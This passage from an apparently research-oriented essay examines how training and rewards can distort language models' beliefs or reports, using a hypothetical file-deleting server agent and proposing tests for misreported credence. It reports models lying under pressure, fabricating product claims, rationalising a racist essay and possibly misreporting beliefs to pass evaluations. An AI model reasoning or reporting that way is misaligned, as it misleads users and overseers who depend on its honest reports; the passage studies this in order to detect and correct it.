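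The trained models then received new questions, along with written principles that opposed their training. For instance, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to follow principles favouring long-term benefit. It had to state which answer it thought correct, work through the principles one by one, and then answer.

All the models followed the principles less as training went on, and their reasoning became more *motivated*, meaning that it worked towards a conclusion the model already favoured. One model defended an immediate payoff by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the anger it caused would lead to social change. Models trained to prefer safety found reasons not to follow principles that favoured risk, and vice versa.

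Howe and Carroll had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). They gave the judge the principles and a list of warning signs, such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples from one setting. The researcher's and the model's scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, which is good agreement for such a subjective scale.

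The setup made motivated reasoning likely because the rewards completely opposed the later principles, and asking the model for its own view first encouraged it to defend that view afterwards. When Howe and Carroll only told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily. They ran each experiment once, on one small model.

The experiment examined the models' justifications but did not measure their credences before or after training, such as how likely they thought they were to need the money in a year. Choosing between a safe option and a risky one is also a decision about what to do, so values may play a direct role in it. The models' main fault was distorting their instructions. But justifications like theirs contain factual claims, and a server agent that writes "nobody is likely to need these files" to defend a deletion may later rely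 on that claim.

### Whether training changes beliefs or only statements

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that RLHF can change a model's statements more than its beliefs. The title uses Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper tests two small models as shopping assistants, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. A customer wants a certain feature, and the assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has it, shows that the product lacks it, or leaves the question open. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

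| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs from the probabilities they gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. They then compared these beliefs with the models' claims using an index of indifference to truth, which is 0 when claims perfectly match or perfectly reverse beliefs and 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285. They conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

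This is a reasonable interpretation, though the multiple-choice answers also come from the retrained network. The test also made it easy for the model to keep accurate beliefs, because it was given the product information. An agent that has to infer from patchy logs whether anyone uses a folder could much more easily get it wrong.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) similarly separate honesty from accuracy. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. They also give it a reason to deny that fact, such as having it write a press statement for a client. If the model contradicts its neutral answer, they count that as a lie. On 1,500 examples, the ten models they list lied between 26.6 per cent of the time (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 per cent (Grok 2). Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were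 not more honest.

These models are from early 2025, and the benchmark doesn't compare them before and after preference training. It does show that a model's answer to a neutral question can reveal a belief that its answer under pressure conceals. But if training had also changed the neutral answer, the two answers would agree, and the benchmark would count the model as honest. Ren and colleagues' separate measure of accuracy would be more useful for detecting that change.

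Other researchers use a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as characters with outdated beliefs, such as an Aristotle who denies that the Earth orbits the Sun. Prompting the models, giving them examples, or training them to imitate such answers changed what they said but had little effect on the probe's results. A method for training a model's general character had a somewhat larger effect. The largest effect, a broad shift in the model's representation of truth, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

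*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes training a model to assert false facts. A probe showed that the true version survived in the model to very different degrees, depending on the fact. The model behaved worst in other respects where the true version survived most strongly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines reinforcement learning and gives evidence that some models retained information about the truth even after they began giving the same verdict every time.

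Training can change a model internally without changing its beliefs. *MENTIS* (2026) measures how preference training reorients patterns inside a network, and distinguishes this from revising a belief as a person would. Training can also make a model's beliefs too extreme while leaving them in the right order. Adam Kalai and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. They warn that later training can disrupt this calibration.

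Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured the effect in four families of open models. Preference training increased their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points on average but hardly changed their accuracy. Rescaling the probabilities by one fitted constant removed most of the increase. This kind of overconfidence doesn't favour any particular conclusion, so it needn't break Douglas's rule, and it is comparatively easy to correct.

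This evidence suggests that training changes an agent's statements more readily than its internal estimates, but some kinds of training change both. A truth probe can show that a network still contains the right answer, but not that the agent uses it when deciding what to delete. Engineers therefore have good reason to stop rewarding convenient reports, even if the underlying beliefs seem unchanged.

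### Penalising wrong answers

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Developers who select models by these scores will therefore tend to select the ones that guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The action threshold *L* / (*L* + *G*) is then exactly *t*, so answering pays only when the model's credence is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 a mistake costs 3 points, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 version gives 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

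The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the rule on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more questions as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

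Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, because some of the answers it withheld were right. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers stated in the question, its score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer would therefore adopt the method only if they counted mistakes as well as correct answers.

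That study changed the questions and the scoring, not the training. It is less certain whether training can teach a model to follow a stated threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, answered if its confidence was above about 39 per cent, and that it declined more questions when told to use a higher threshold. Moon's smaller models were much less responsive to the threshold. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 per cent, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 within that format made almost no difference.

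Moon then trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its confidence was above the stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31 per cent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 per cent at an untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 per cent and declined nearly all the questions it had been likely to get right. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1 per cent to more than 93 per cent. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering less as the threshold rose, but the added line also made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The two-threshold method worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure isn't universal.

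Even where it works, training on one threshold rewards a decision and not a credence. An agent that overestimates every probability can still decline the right questions if it has also learned too high a threshold. Using many thresholds removes this freedom. Suppose *t* is drawn at random between 0 and 1, declining earns *t*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that answers whenever *t* is below some number *q* earns on average

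*pq* + (1 − *q*²)/2

The slope is *p* − *q*, so the best *q* is *p*. The function being maximized is the squared-error score, apart from a constant and a factor of one half. Using a proper scoring rule amounts to rewarding the agent for choosing correctly at every threshold at once.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

Engineers can therefore ask for an answer together with a probability that it is correct, and reward both. Let *x* now be 1 if the answer is correct. The reward is

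*x* − (*q* − *x*)²

If the agent's credence in its answer is *p*, it maximizes its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*, which gives *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the agent should also give the answer it thinks is most likely to be right. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and reported that it greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

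The reward always favours the likelier answer only if the penalty for a bad probability has no more weight than correctness. If the penalty counts double, an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12, whereas an agent that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports a probability of 0 earns 0. Engineers who increase the penalty's weight to outweigh a bonus for optimism may therefore train the agent to prefer answers it knows are wrong.

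A model can also fail to learn what the score is meant to teach. Moon took the probability that OLMo 3 gave when asked whether its own answer was correct, adjusted it using labelled questions, and trained the model to state the result. In two of three attempts, the model stated 29 per cent for almost every answer. By some measures this was better than its previous claims of near-certainty, but giving almost every answer the same probability does not help in deciding which ones to trust. Qwen2.5-7B learned to state 14 different probabilities, which were useful for choosing when to answer.

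These rewards require somebody to find out what was true, which is easy for quiz questions but harder for the server agent. If the company records a deleted folder as "in use" only when someone complains, it will miss employees who don't notice the loss until much later. A proper scoring rule would then train the agent to predict complaints. Engineers could get better labels by archiving a random sample of folders and checking for a year whether anybody asks for them, but this delays training and uses storage that the company wanted to free.

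### Separate signals for prediction and action

A bonus can distort an estimate only if it reaches the part of the system that produces the estimate. Engineers can prevent this by training a predictor with a proper scoring rule alone. They then freeze the predictor, give its estimates to the part of the agent that acts, and train that part on the company's payoffs. When a deletion earns a reward, the resulting training update changes how the agent acts on an estimate of 0.7 but cannot raise that estimate to 0.99. Engineers should also choose between versions of the predictor for accuracy, not for how many folders the whole agent clears, as Bengio and colleagues require for Scientist AI.

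Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, separate the signals less completely, within a single model. They argue that rewarding only the final answer encourages false statements in the reasoning. In 200 cases where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went wrong and its non-reasoning counterpart did not, most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps. Li and Ng therefore check each sentence of a model's reasoning against a body of evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. They add the average score to the reward for a correct answer, which discourages contradicted sentences even when the final answer is right.

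They report fewer false statements and better mathematical reasoning. Applied to the server agent, this method would penalise the sentence "nobody has opened this folder since March" if the log shows a visit in May, even if the deletion turned out well. But the checker is another language model, and it can judge only claims on which the evidence is clear. Scoring whether a sentence is supported also does little to show whether the agent should have assigned a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.7.

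The most complete way to separate belief from decision is to decide outside the network. Moon asked OLMo 3 whether its answer was correct, adjusted the probability it gave using 2,540 labelled questions, and released the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded the stated threshold. At thresholds up to 0.75, this method scored better than both the original model and the one trained to decide for itself, but at 0.9 it scored slightly worse than declining every question.

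It also needs an extra query for every answer, and enough labels from the same source as the questions it will be used on. With only 100 labelled questions, its score at the 0.75 threshold fell below zero. In Moon's wider set of models, an adjustment fitted to one collection of questions and applied to another did worse at that threshold than declining every question. An administrator who calibrated the server agent on engineers' folders could have the same problem with accountants' folders.

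Sharing a network between the predictor and the actor can also undermine their separation, because training one may change the other. Or the actor may learn to ignore the predictor and form its own estimate from the raw logs. And if the actor chooses which logs the predictor sees, its goals can still affect the prediction.

### The case for training predictors on decisions

Some researchers recommend nearly the opposite. In *decision-focused learning*, engineers train a predictor to produce good decisions rather than the most accurate predictions. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas developed an influential version called "smart predict, then optimize". Proponents argue that since no predictor is perfect, its errors should fall where they do the least harm. If a company deletes a folder only when the probability that it is safe to delete exceeds 0.99, the company gains nothing from knowing whether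 that probability is 0.2 or 0.4.

A small example shows that this can work. Suppose the server has equal numbers of folders unopened for zero, one and two years, and that 30, 90 and 90 per cent respectively are abandoned. The predictor can only fit a straight line to these figures. Archiving has the same payoffs as before, a gain of 1 or a loss of 5, so its threshold is about 0.83. Staff later find a quicker way to restore archived files, reducing the loss to 3 and the threshold to 0.75. The last two columns give the total value of archiving decisions for one folder of each age.

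| Predictor | Estimates for 0, 1 and 2 years | Value when a mistake loses 5 | Value when it loses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Line trained for accuracy | 0.40, 0.70, 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Line trained on the original decision | 0.80, 0.88, 0.96 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

The line with the smallest squared error puts the middle group at 0.70, so the agent leaves those folders alone and gains only 0.4. The line trained on decisions has much larger errors, but it puts every group on the correct side of 0.83, so the agent gains 0.8, as much as it would if it knew the true frequencies.

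The decision-trained line causes problems when somebody reuses its estimates. At the new threshold of 0.75, the agent archives the newest folders because their estimate is 0.80, although only 30 per cent of them are abandoned. These decisions lose 1.8 each on average, which more than cancels the gains from the others. If an administrator asks how many of 300 folders are abandoned, the decision-trained line gives 264, while the true figure is 210. The line trained for accuracy gives the right total, despite its errors on each group.

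Training on decision quality also leaves the estimates largely undetermined. A line of 0.70, 0.85 and 1.00 would produce the same choices at the original threshold, so those choices alone give no reason to prefer either line. The estimates also violate prize independence, because they depend on the payoffs used in training. If engineers changed the loss and retrained the predictor on the same records, its "probability" for the same folder could change.

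This is acceptable for a program with one fixed decision, as long as nobody calls its output a probability. It resembles the pessimistic estimates that some programs use for a single choice. The gain can be real: Moon mentions work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models that were each trained for one high penalty did better than a threshold applied afterwards. But the server agent uses the same estimates to archive, delete, report and plan, and its payoffs change.

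As a compromise, engineers can use the payoffs to determine where accuracy matters most. Suppose they count each one-year folder ten times when fitting the line, whether or not it was abandoned, because those folders are close to the threshold. The estimates become 0.55, 0.85 and 1.00 (the last one capped), and the agent now makes the best choice under both payoffs. Giving extra weight only to the folders *in use* would instead lower the estimates on purpose. If the predictor could also fit a curve, its estimates would be 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90 under any weights, because those values give the smallest error, so the extra weight would no longer distort anything. Values would then have influenced how carefully the predictor learned about each group, which is an indirect role. A better predictor also removes most of the case for decision-focused training, because no estimates lead to better decisions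 than the true frequencies.

### What developers' written rules require

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers how Claude should form beliefs as well as how it should report them. It asks Claude to follow the evidence where it leads and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones, and ideally more strictly. It warns against motivated reasoning, especially towards conclusions that would let Claude finish some version of a task. It also asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence in a belief than it has.

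The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, focus more on what an assistant tells people. The assistant should help users find the truth, avoid flattering them, and mention uncertainty when it could affect what they do. When a mistake could have serious consequences, the assistant should be more cautious and more explicit about its uncertainty. Anthropic's document treats high stakes mainly as a reason to act carefully, for example by pausing for a person's approval before a destructive step.

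Both approaches are compatible with Douglas's distinction, since the stakes affect what the model says or does, not how probable it thinks a claim is. Anthropic's preference for stricter scrutiny of convenient conclusions gives the server agent a good reason to open another log before accepting that a folder is abandoned, but not to lower its credence in that conclusion as a precaution.

Neither document sets a numerical threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, a wrong answer could score −0.01 or −99 without changing that ranking. The model should answer when its credence exceeds about 1 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. General rules for every user can hardly be more exact, so a company that deploys an agent has to supply the numbers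 itself.

Howe and Carroll's experiment gives a reason not to rely on written principles alone. Their models were shown the principles but increasingly argued for ways around them, because training had rewarded something else. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, which should help, but a company that later trains the model to clear servers could still reward it for breaking the rule.

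## Testing whether values have moved a belief

Careful training makes an agent's goals less likely to distort its beliefs, but someone still has to check whether they have. Elliott doubts that scientists can check for this in themselves or each other. He grants that the distinction between direct and indirect roles may be part of an ideal for science, but he thinks it works poorly for policing scientists, because people often can't tell what role a value played in their own reasoning.

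Elliott imagines a regulatory scientist who hates the chemical industry and chooses a model that tends to overestimate how harmful chemicals are. The scientist's values play an indirect role if he wants to avoid clearing a toxic chemical by mistake, and a direct role if he wants to cause the industry financial trouble. Elliott thinks the scientist probably couldn't tell which role they played. His colleagues would have to trust both his self-knowledge and his honesty, and scientists rarely discuss their motives in journal articles.

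A scientist accused of wishful thinking can also defend herself easily. She can say that she accepted the theory only for practical purposes, that her values didn't affect how she read the evidence, or that her critics require a different amount of evidence. She may be sincere. Elliott cites the philosopher John Heil's example of a child who learns to be cautious about believing bad things about his friends. The child may be demanding more evidence against them or giving too little weight to the evidence he has, and he is unlikely to know which.

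Douglas suggested looking at how scientists behave over time, since an indirect value, unlike a direct one, should lose its influence as evidence comes in. Elliott replies that people often have to settle a dispute before then, and that a scientist can always say an error would be so terrible that the remaining doubt still justifies caution. Blatant cases, such as ignoring all the data that conflict with a theory, are easier to spot, but we can condemn them without Douglas's distinction.

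### What rerunning an agent can settle

To test whether values have moved an agent's belief, an evaluator can give two copies of the agent the same logs and tell one that deleting the folder earns a large reward and the other that it earns a small one. She then compares their credences. This is close to having the regulatory scientist forget his dislike of the industry and read the same studies again, which nobody can do. The test doesn't require either copy to know why it believes what it does.

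Reruns also make Douglas's check much faster. The evaluator can prepare several versions of the logs, from nearly uninformative to conclusive, and with each version vary how bad a wrong deletion would be. The severity of the error should affect the agent's choice less and less as its credence approaches certainty. It is a reason to raise the threshold for acting, but it should never change the credence.

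This is a good answer to Elliott if the rule concerns what may change a credence. It doesn't defend the version that sorts values by the consequences they concern, because the worth of disk space is both the benefit of a correct deletion and the loss from wrongly keeping a folder. Prize independence doesn't require knowing which of the two the agent was considering.

Reruns also show only how an agent tends to behave, whereas the critics Elliott describes, who criticise a particular scientist, would want to know more than that. If a large reward inflates the agent's credence in 30 per cent of runs, the evaluator still can't be sure whether it did so in the run where the agent deleted a folder.

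### The changed-stakes test

The test has five steps.

1. Fix the evidence. The evaluator saves the logs and gives every copy of the agent exactly those logs, with no means of finding more. Otherwise a larger reward might lead one copy to search further, and new evidence would look like a distortion.
2. Vary only the stakes or the favoured answer. She can change the reward for deletion, or ask one copy to free up space and another to find folders that people still use. The agent should learn the stakes before it reads the logs, so that they have a chance to affect how it reads them.
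3. Ask for the probability and the choice in separate contexts. An agent that gives both in one reply may adjust one to fit the other.
4. Repeat each question many times to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
5. Compare the probabilities with what turned out to be true.

The third step needs care, because separate runs can reach different credences from the same logs, as Smolin and Wilder found. In a long job, the evaluator can save the agent's state after the agent has read the logs, then ask one copy for a probability and let another choose.

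The more times she repeats the question, the smaller the effect she can detect. Suppose the agent's answers about the same folder, with the same stakes, have a standard deviation of 0.10. Two single answers will typically differ by about 0.10 × √2 = 0.14, even if the stakes have no effect. With 200 answers at each level of reward, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.10 × √(2/200) = 0.01, so a shift of 0.03 would be detectable. She should also look at the direction of the shift. An agent whose credence rises for half the folders and falls for the other half may be unstable, but it isn't leaning towards the rewarded answer.

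She also has to confirm that the stakes matter to the agent, which she can do by checking that they change its choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) shows why she can't assume this. Seven language models chose between outcomes so consistently that a fitted ranking predicted about 94 per cent of their other choices, but, as the title indicates, these preferences did not become incentives. If an agent ignores the reward on offer, it will pass the test even if a reward it cared about would distort its beliefs.

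This weakens one of the more encouraging results so far. The models that Wang and colleagues tested kept their stated confidence steady as penalties rose, but they hardly changed their decisions either, so they may have ignored the penalties.

### Four diagnoses

Suppose the server agent has deleted a folder that people were using, and the evaluator wants to know why. The numbers here are invented. She takes a large set of folders with very similar logs, archives them for a year, and finds that 70 per cent were abandoned, so the logs support a credence of about 0.70 that such a folder is abandoned.

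A wrong deletion loses 99 points. She tests the agent with two rewards for a correct deletion, 1 point and 11 points, which give credence thresholds for deleting of 99/100 = 0.99 and 99/110 = 0.90. With a credence of 0.70, the agent shouldn't delete the folder with either reward.

The evaluator also asks a side question with fixed payoffs. The disk is failing, and the agent can give up 10 points to protect the files, which saves 99 points if anybody uses them. At a credence of 0.70 that the folder is abandoned, the expected saving is 0.30 × 99 = 29.7 points, so the agent should protect the files. At 0.95, the expected saving is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 points, so it should not. The evaluator leaves the reward for deletion in the agent's instructions because she wants to know whether that reward also affects the belief behind this decision.

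In the table, each arrow runs from the small reward to the large one.

| Diagnosis | Stated credence | Pays to protect the files? | Deletes the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | 0.70 → 0.70 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes |
| Distorted belief | 0.70 → 0.95 | Yes → no | No → yes |
| Misreported belief | 0.70 → 0.95 | Yes → yes | No → yes |
| Honest error | 0.95 → 0.95 | No → no | No → yes |

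With the large reward, the agent deletes the folder in every row. If its threshold is wrong, it states the credence that the logs support and deletes the folder anyway. A program that blocks deletions when the stated credence is below the proper threshold would stop it.

If the reward has distorted its belief, the agent states a higher credence and stops protecting the files, even though the side question's payoffs haven't changed. It stops because its credence of 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.90. This agent breaks Douglas's rule, so engineers have to keep the reward from influencing the estimate.

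An agent that misreports its belief gives a probability of 0.95 that the folder is abandoned, but still spends resources protecting the files, as if it thought people might well be using them. Its threshold for deletion is also too low, since it deletes the folder without being confident that it is abandoned, and the false report hides this. Engineers should look for anything in its training that rewarded reporting high probabilities.

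In the last row, the agent is wrong by the same amount whatever the reward. It may have misjudged how often people open old files. Its thresholds are fine, but it needs better evidence or a correction to its probabilities.

The side question isn't conclusive, because an agent's choices depend on its values as well as its beliefs. A larger reward might have made the agent care less about lost files, and it would then refuse to pay even if its credence hadn't changed. The evaluator should therefore ask several side questions with different kinds of payoff, including some where the files are not at risk. If a higher credence explains all the answers, a change in values becomes a much less natural explanation.

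Real agents may have several faults at once. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.70, and an agent states 0.80 with a small reward and 0.90 with a large one, then 0.10 of the error was already there with the small reward and the large reward added another 0.10.

The evaluator needs the outcomes even when an agent's stated confidence fits its choices, because that confidence can still be a poor guide to what is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects whether it will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. On one set of short factual questions, GPT-4o declined to answer 85 per cent of those it had previously got wrong, but also 65 per cent of those it had got right.

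### Stated beliefs and medical decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops tests for whether a model's stated probability could be the belief behind its decisions. The tests check whether some roughly rational decision-maker, with any values at all, could hold the stated belief and make the same choices, so they don't require knowing the model's values.

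The study used four medical tasks. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and on colic in crying infants, used probability models built by an expert in children's medicine. For each task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout were each given 200 cases, five times per case. In one context, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

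A test of *sufficiency* checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model's decision reveals about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.60 probability of being ill, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill and clears the other 50. If 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second are ill, the stated probability is right on average, but the model must have based its decisions on information about who is ill that it left out of that number. Neither ordinary risk aversion nor unusual values can explain this, as long as the values concern only the decision and whether the patient is ill.

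All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. Most of the failures were small, however. Yamin and colleagues measured their size by how much adding the model's decision to its stated probability improved a prediction of who was ill. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for three of the configurations and 15 per cent for Llama. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek, the average was too uncertain to rule out zero improvement. The reduction was largest on the heart disease task, at 16 per cent, and smallest on the fever task, at 2 per cent.

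A test of *monotonicity* checks whether a model's stated probabilities guide its decisions. As the probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. It isn't obvious where deferring ranks among the three possible actions, so Yamin and colleagues sorted each model's probabilities into five groups, from low to high, and looked for any way of valuing the actions that would make the average value rise from each group to the next. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were consistent with a weaker pattern in which the average never falls, and one, Llama on fever, did not fit even that pattern.

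Together, these two tests show everything an outsider can learn from stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes within a single task without assuming anything about the model's values. A model that passes both behaves like some agent that believes what it says. Yamin and colleagues add that passing doesn't prove the model believes what it says, and that a sophisticated system could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

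They also compared the probabilities the model stated under two wordings, a plain one and one warning that its answer would be scored by squared error. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the warning gives an honest model no reason to change its answer.

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated answers | Typical difference between the two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
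| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Since two independent answers with a standard deviation of 0.10 typically differ by 0.14, only Llama's figure suggests that the wording had an effect.

Yamin and colleagues connect this comparison with prize independence, but it only partly tests that property. A squared-error score rewards accuracy equally whether the patient is ill or healthy, so it gives the agent no incentive to overstate the probability of illness. A server agent could give the same probability that a folder is abandoned whether or not it is told that its forecast will be scored, but give a higher one when told that every abandoned folder earns 11 points.

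A further check tested whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. If a folder could belong to either accounts or engineering, the probability that it is abandoned should equal the average of the probabilities that it is abandoned given each owner, weighted by how likely each department is to own it. The models' medical probabilities broke the equivalent rule considerably more than those of a simple statistical baseline, even for models that did well on the other tests. So a model's decisions can be fairly consistent with its stated beliefs even when those beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

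### An experiment that varies the stakes

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the same group, reports a more direct test in an appendix. The researchers used the same four models and medical tasks. Before asking for the probability of illness, they told the models how bad it would be to miss a sick patient, to diagnose a healthy one or to defer, and they varied how bad each would be.

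Stated probabilities typically differed from the plain ones by 0.11 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 0.14 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 0.16 for DeepSeek and 0.22 for Llama. The noise figures match the standard deviations in the earlier study, so chance alone would produce differences of about 0.13, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. The differences for both versions of GPT-5 are no larger than chance would produce.

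Llama is well outside it, but its answers shifted just as much when the warning about scoring favoured neither answer, so it may be sensitive to any change in wording. DeepSeek is more interesting because the scoring warning had no visible effect on its answers, while the costs apparently had a modest effect.

The appendix gives the size of these shifts but not their direction. A large penalty for missing a sick patient might have raised the stated probability of illness, which would mean that caution had influenced the estimate. It might equally have raised some probabilities and lowered others. Both would violate prize independence, but only a consistent shift in one direction would look like wishful or fearful thinking.

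Another result in the appendix suggests that the costs changed what the models said more than what they believed. For three of the four models, probabilities stated alongside the costs fit the models' decisions less well than probabilities stated without them, even though the decisions also took the costs into account. If the costs had changed the beliefs behind those decisions, the opposite would be more likely. To predict an agent's choices, an evaluator may therefore do better to ask for its credence without mentioning the payoffs, and to mention them only when testing for their influence.

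None of these experiments gives the full changed-stakes test to an agent doing a long job with real consequences.

### Inferring values from decisions

The main purpose of *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* was to infer the models' values, which would help an evaluator recognise a wrong threshold. The probability at which a model changes its decision shows how it weighs the possible errors, as with the cut-offs in Barkan and colleagues' contracts. For example, if a model can't defer and starts diagnosing an illness at a probability of 0.25, it treats missing a sick patient as three times as bad as wrongly diagnosing a healthy one. Yamin and colleagues used a statistical version of this reasoning that included a penalty for deferring and allowed for some randomness.

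The inference depends on how accurately the agent reports its probability. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to the probabilities and found that their results changed little, but consistent misreporting would be a more serious problem.

They also asked each model to describe the costs it was using. The percentages show how often its decisions matched the best choice under each set of costs.

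| Model | Costs the model described | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The comparison favors the inferred costs, because the researchers apparently fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, the models described their own values badly. Elliott's doubts about introspection seem to apply to language models as much as to scientists, so an evaluator shouldn't settle a diagnosis by asking the agent why it deleted a folder.

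Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the inferred costs in the right direction, but they often stopped short of the target or went past it. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

Somewhat unexpectedly, giving the models correct probabilities made them act as though deferring were more costly than before. If only their beliefs had changed, putting the correct probabilities into each model's usual decision rule would have predicted the benefit. These predictions had a weak *negative* correlation with the actual benefits, −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used new costs, inferred from the decisions the models made after seeing the probabilities.

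If an agent acts differently after an evaluator corrects its belief, she can't conclude that the belief was the problem. For example, she might tell the server agent that the folder has a 0.70 chance of being abandoned and find that the agent no longer deletes it. Seeing an explicit probability may also have changed how the agent weighed the possible losses.

### Cues that bias people

Psychologists have tested people for motivated reasoning for decades, so an evaluator might hope to reuse their experiments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the materials from four studies of American political opinion, which had 8,558 human participants in total. In one study, telling some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to agree with their party about an energy law.

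The models did not respond as people had. Pate and colleagues compared average answers across the conditions of each study, using a correlation that is 1 when models and people put the conditions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study, and most were much lower. Asking some of the models to explain their answers, or giving them the participants' demographic traits, didn't produce a close match either.

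The models may still engage in motivated reasoning. A reminder about party loyalty affects people who have a party, and a language model has no obvious equivalent. A server agent is more likely to lean towards answers that its training rewarded, as the models in Howe and Carroll's experiment did. Most of the questions were also about whether to support a policy, and values may play a direct role in answering that.

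Missing answers could hide a distortion in a changed-stakes test. In the replication, only three of the ten models answered often enough for the researchers to analyse their opinions in all four studies, and for several models the rate of missing answers depended on the information they had received. Suppose a large reward raises the credence of half the copies from 0.70 to 0.95, and those copies decline to state a probability. The other copies will still report 0.70, so the reward will seem to have had no effect. The evaluator should therefore report how many copies declined at each level of reward.

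### What the test can miss

An agent that reasons well can still fail the test, because a change in stakes can be evidence. Suppose the company offers large rewards twice as often for abandoned folders as for folders in use. If an agent has a credence of 0.70 that a folder is abandoned, or odds of 7 to 3, then seeing a large reward should double its odds to 14 to 3, a credence of about 0.82. To avoid mistaking this for a distortion, the evaluator should assign the rewards at random and tell the agent so. The agent may not believe her, particularly if rewards carried information during its training.

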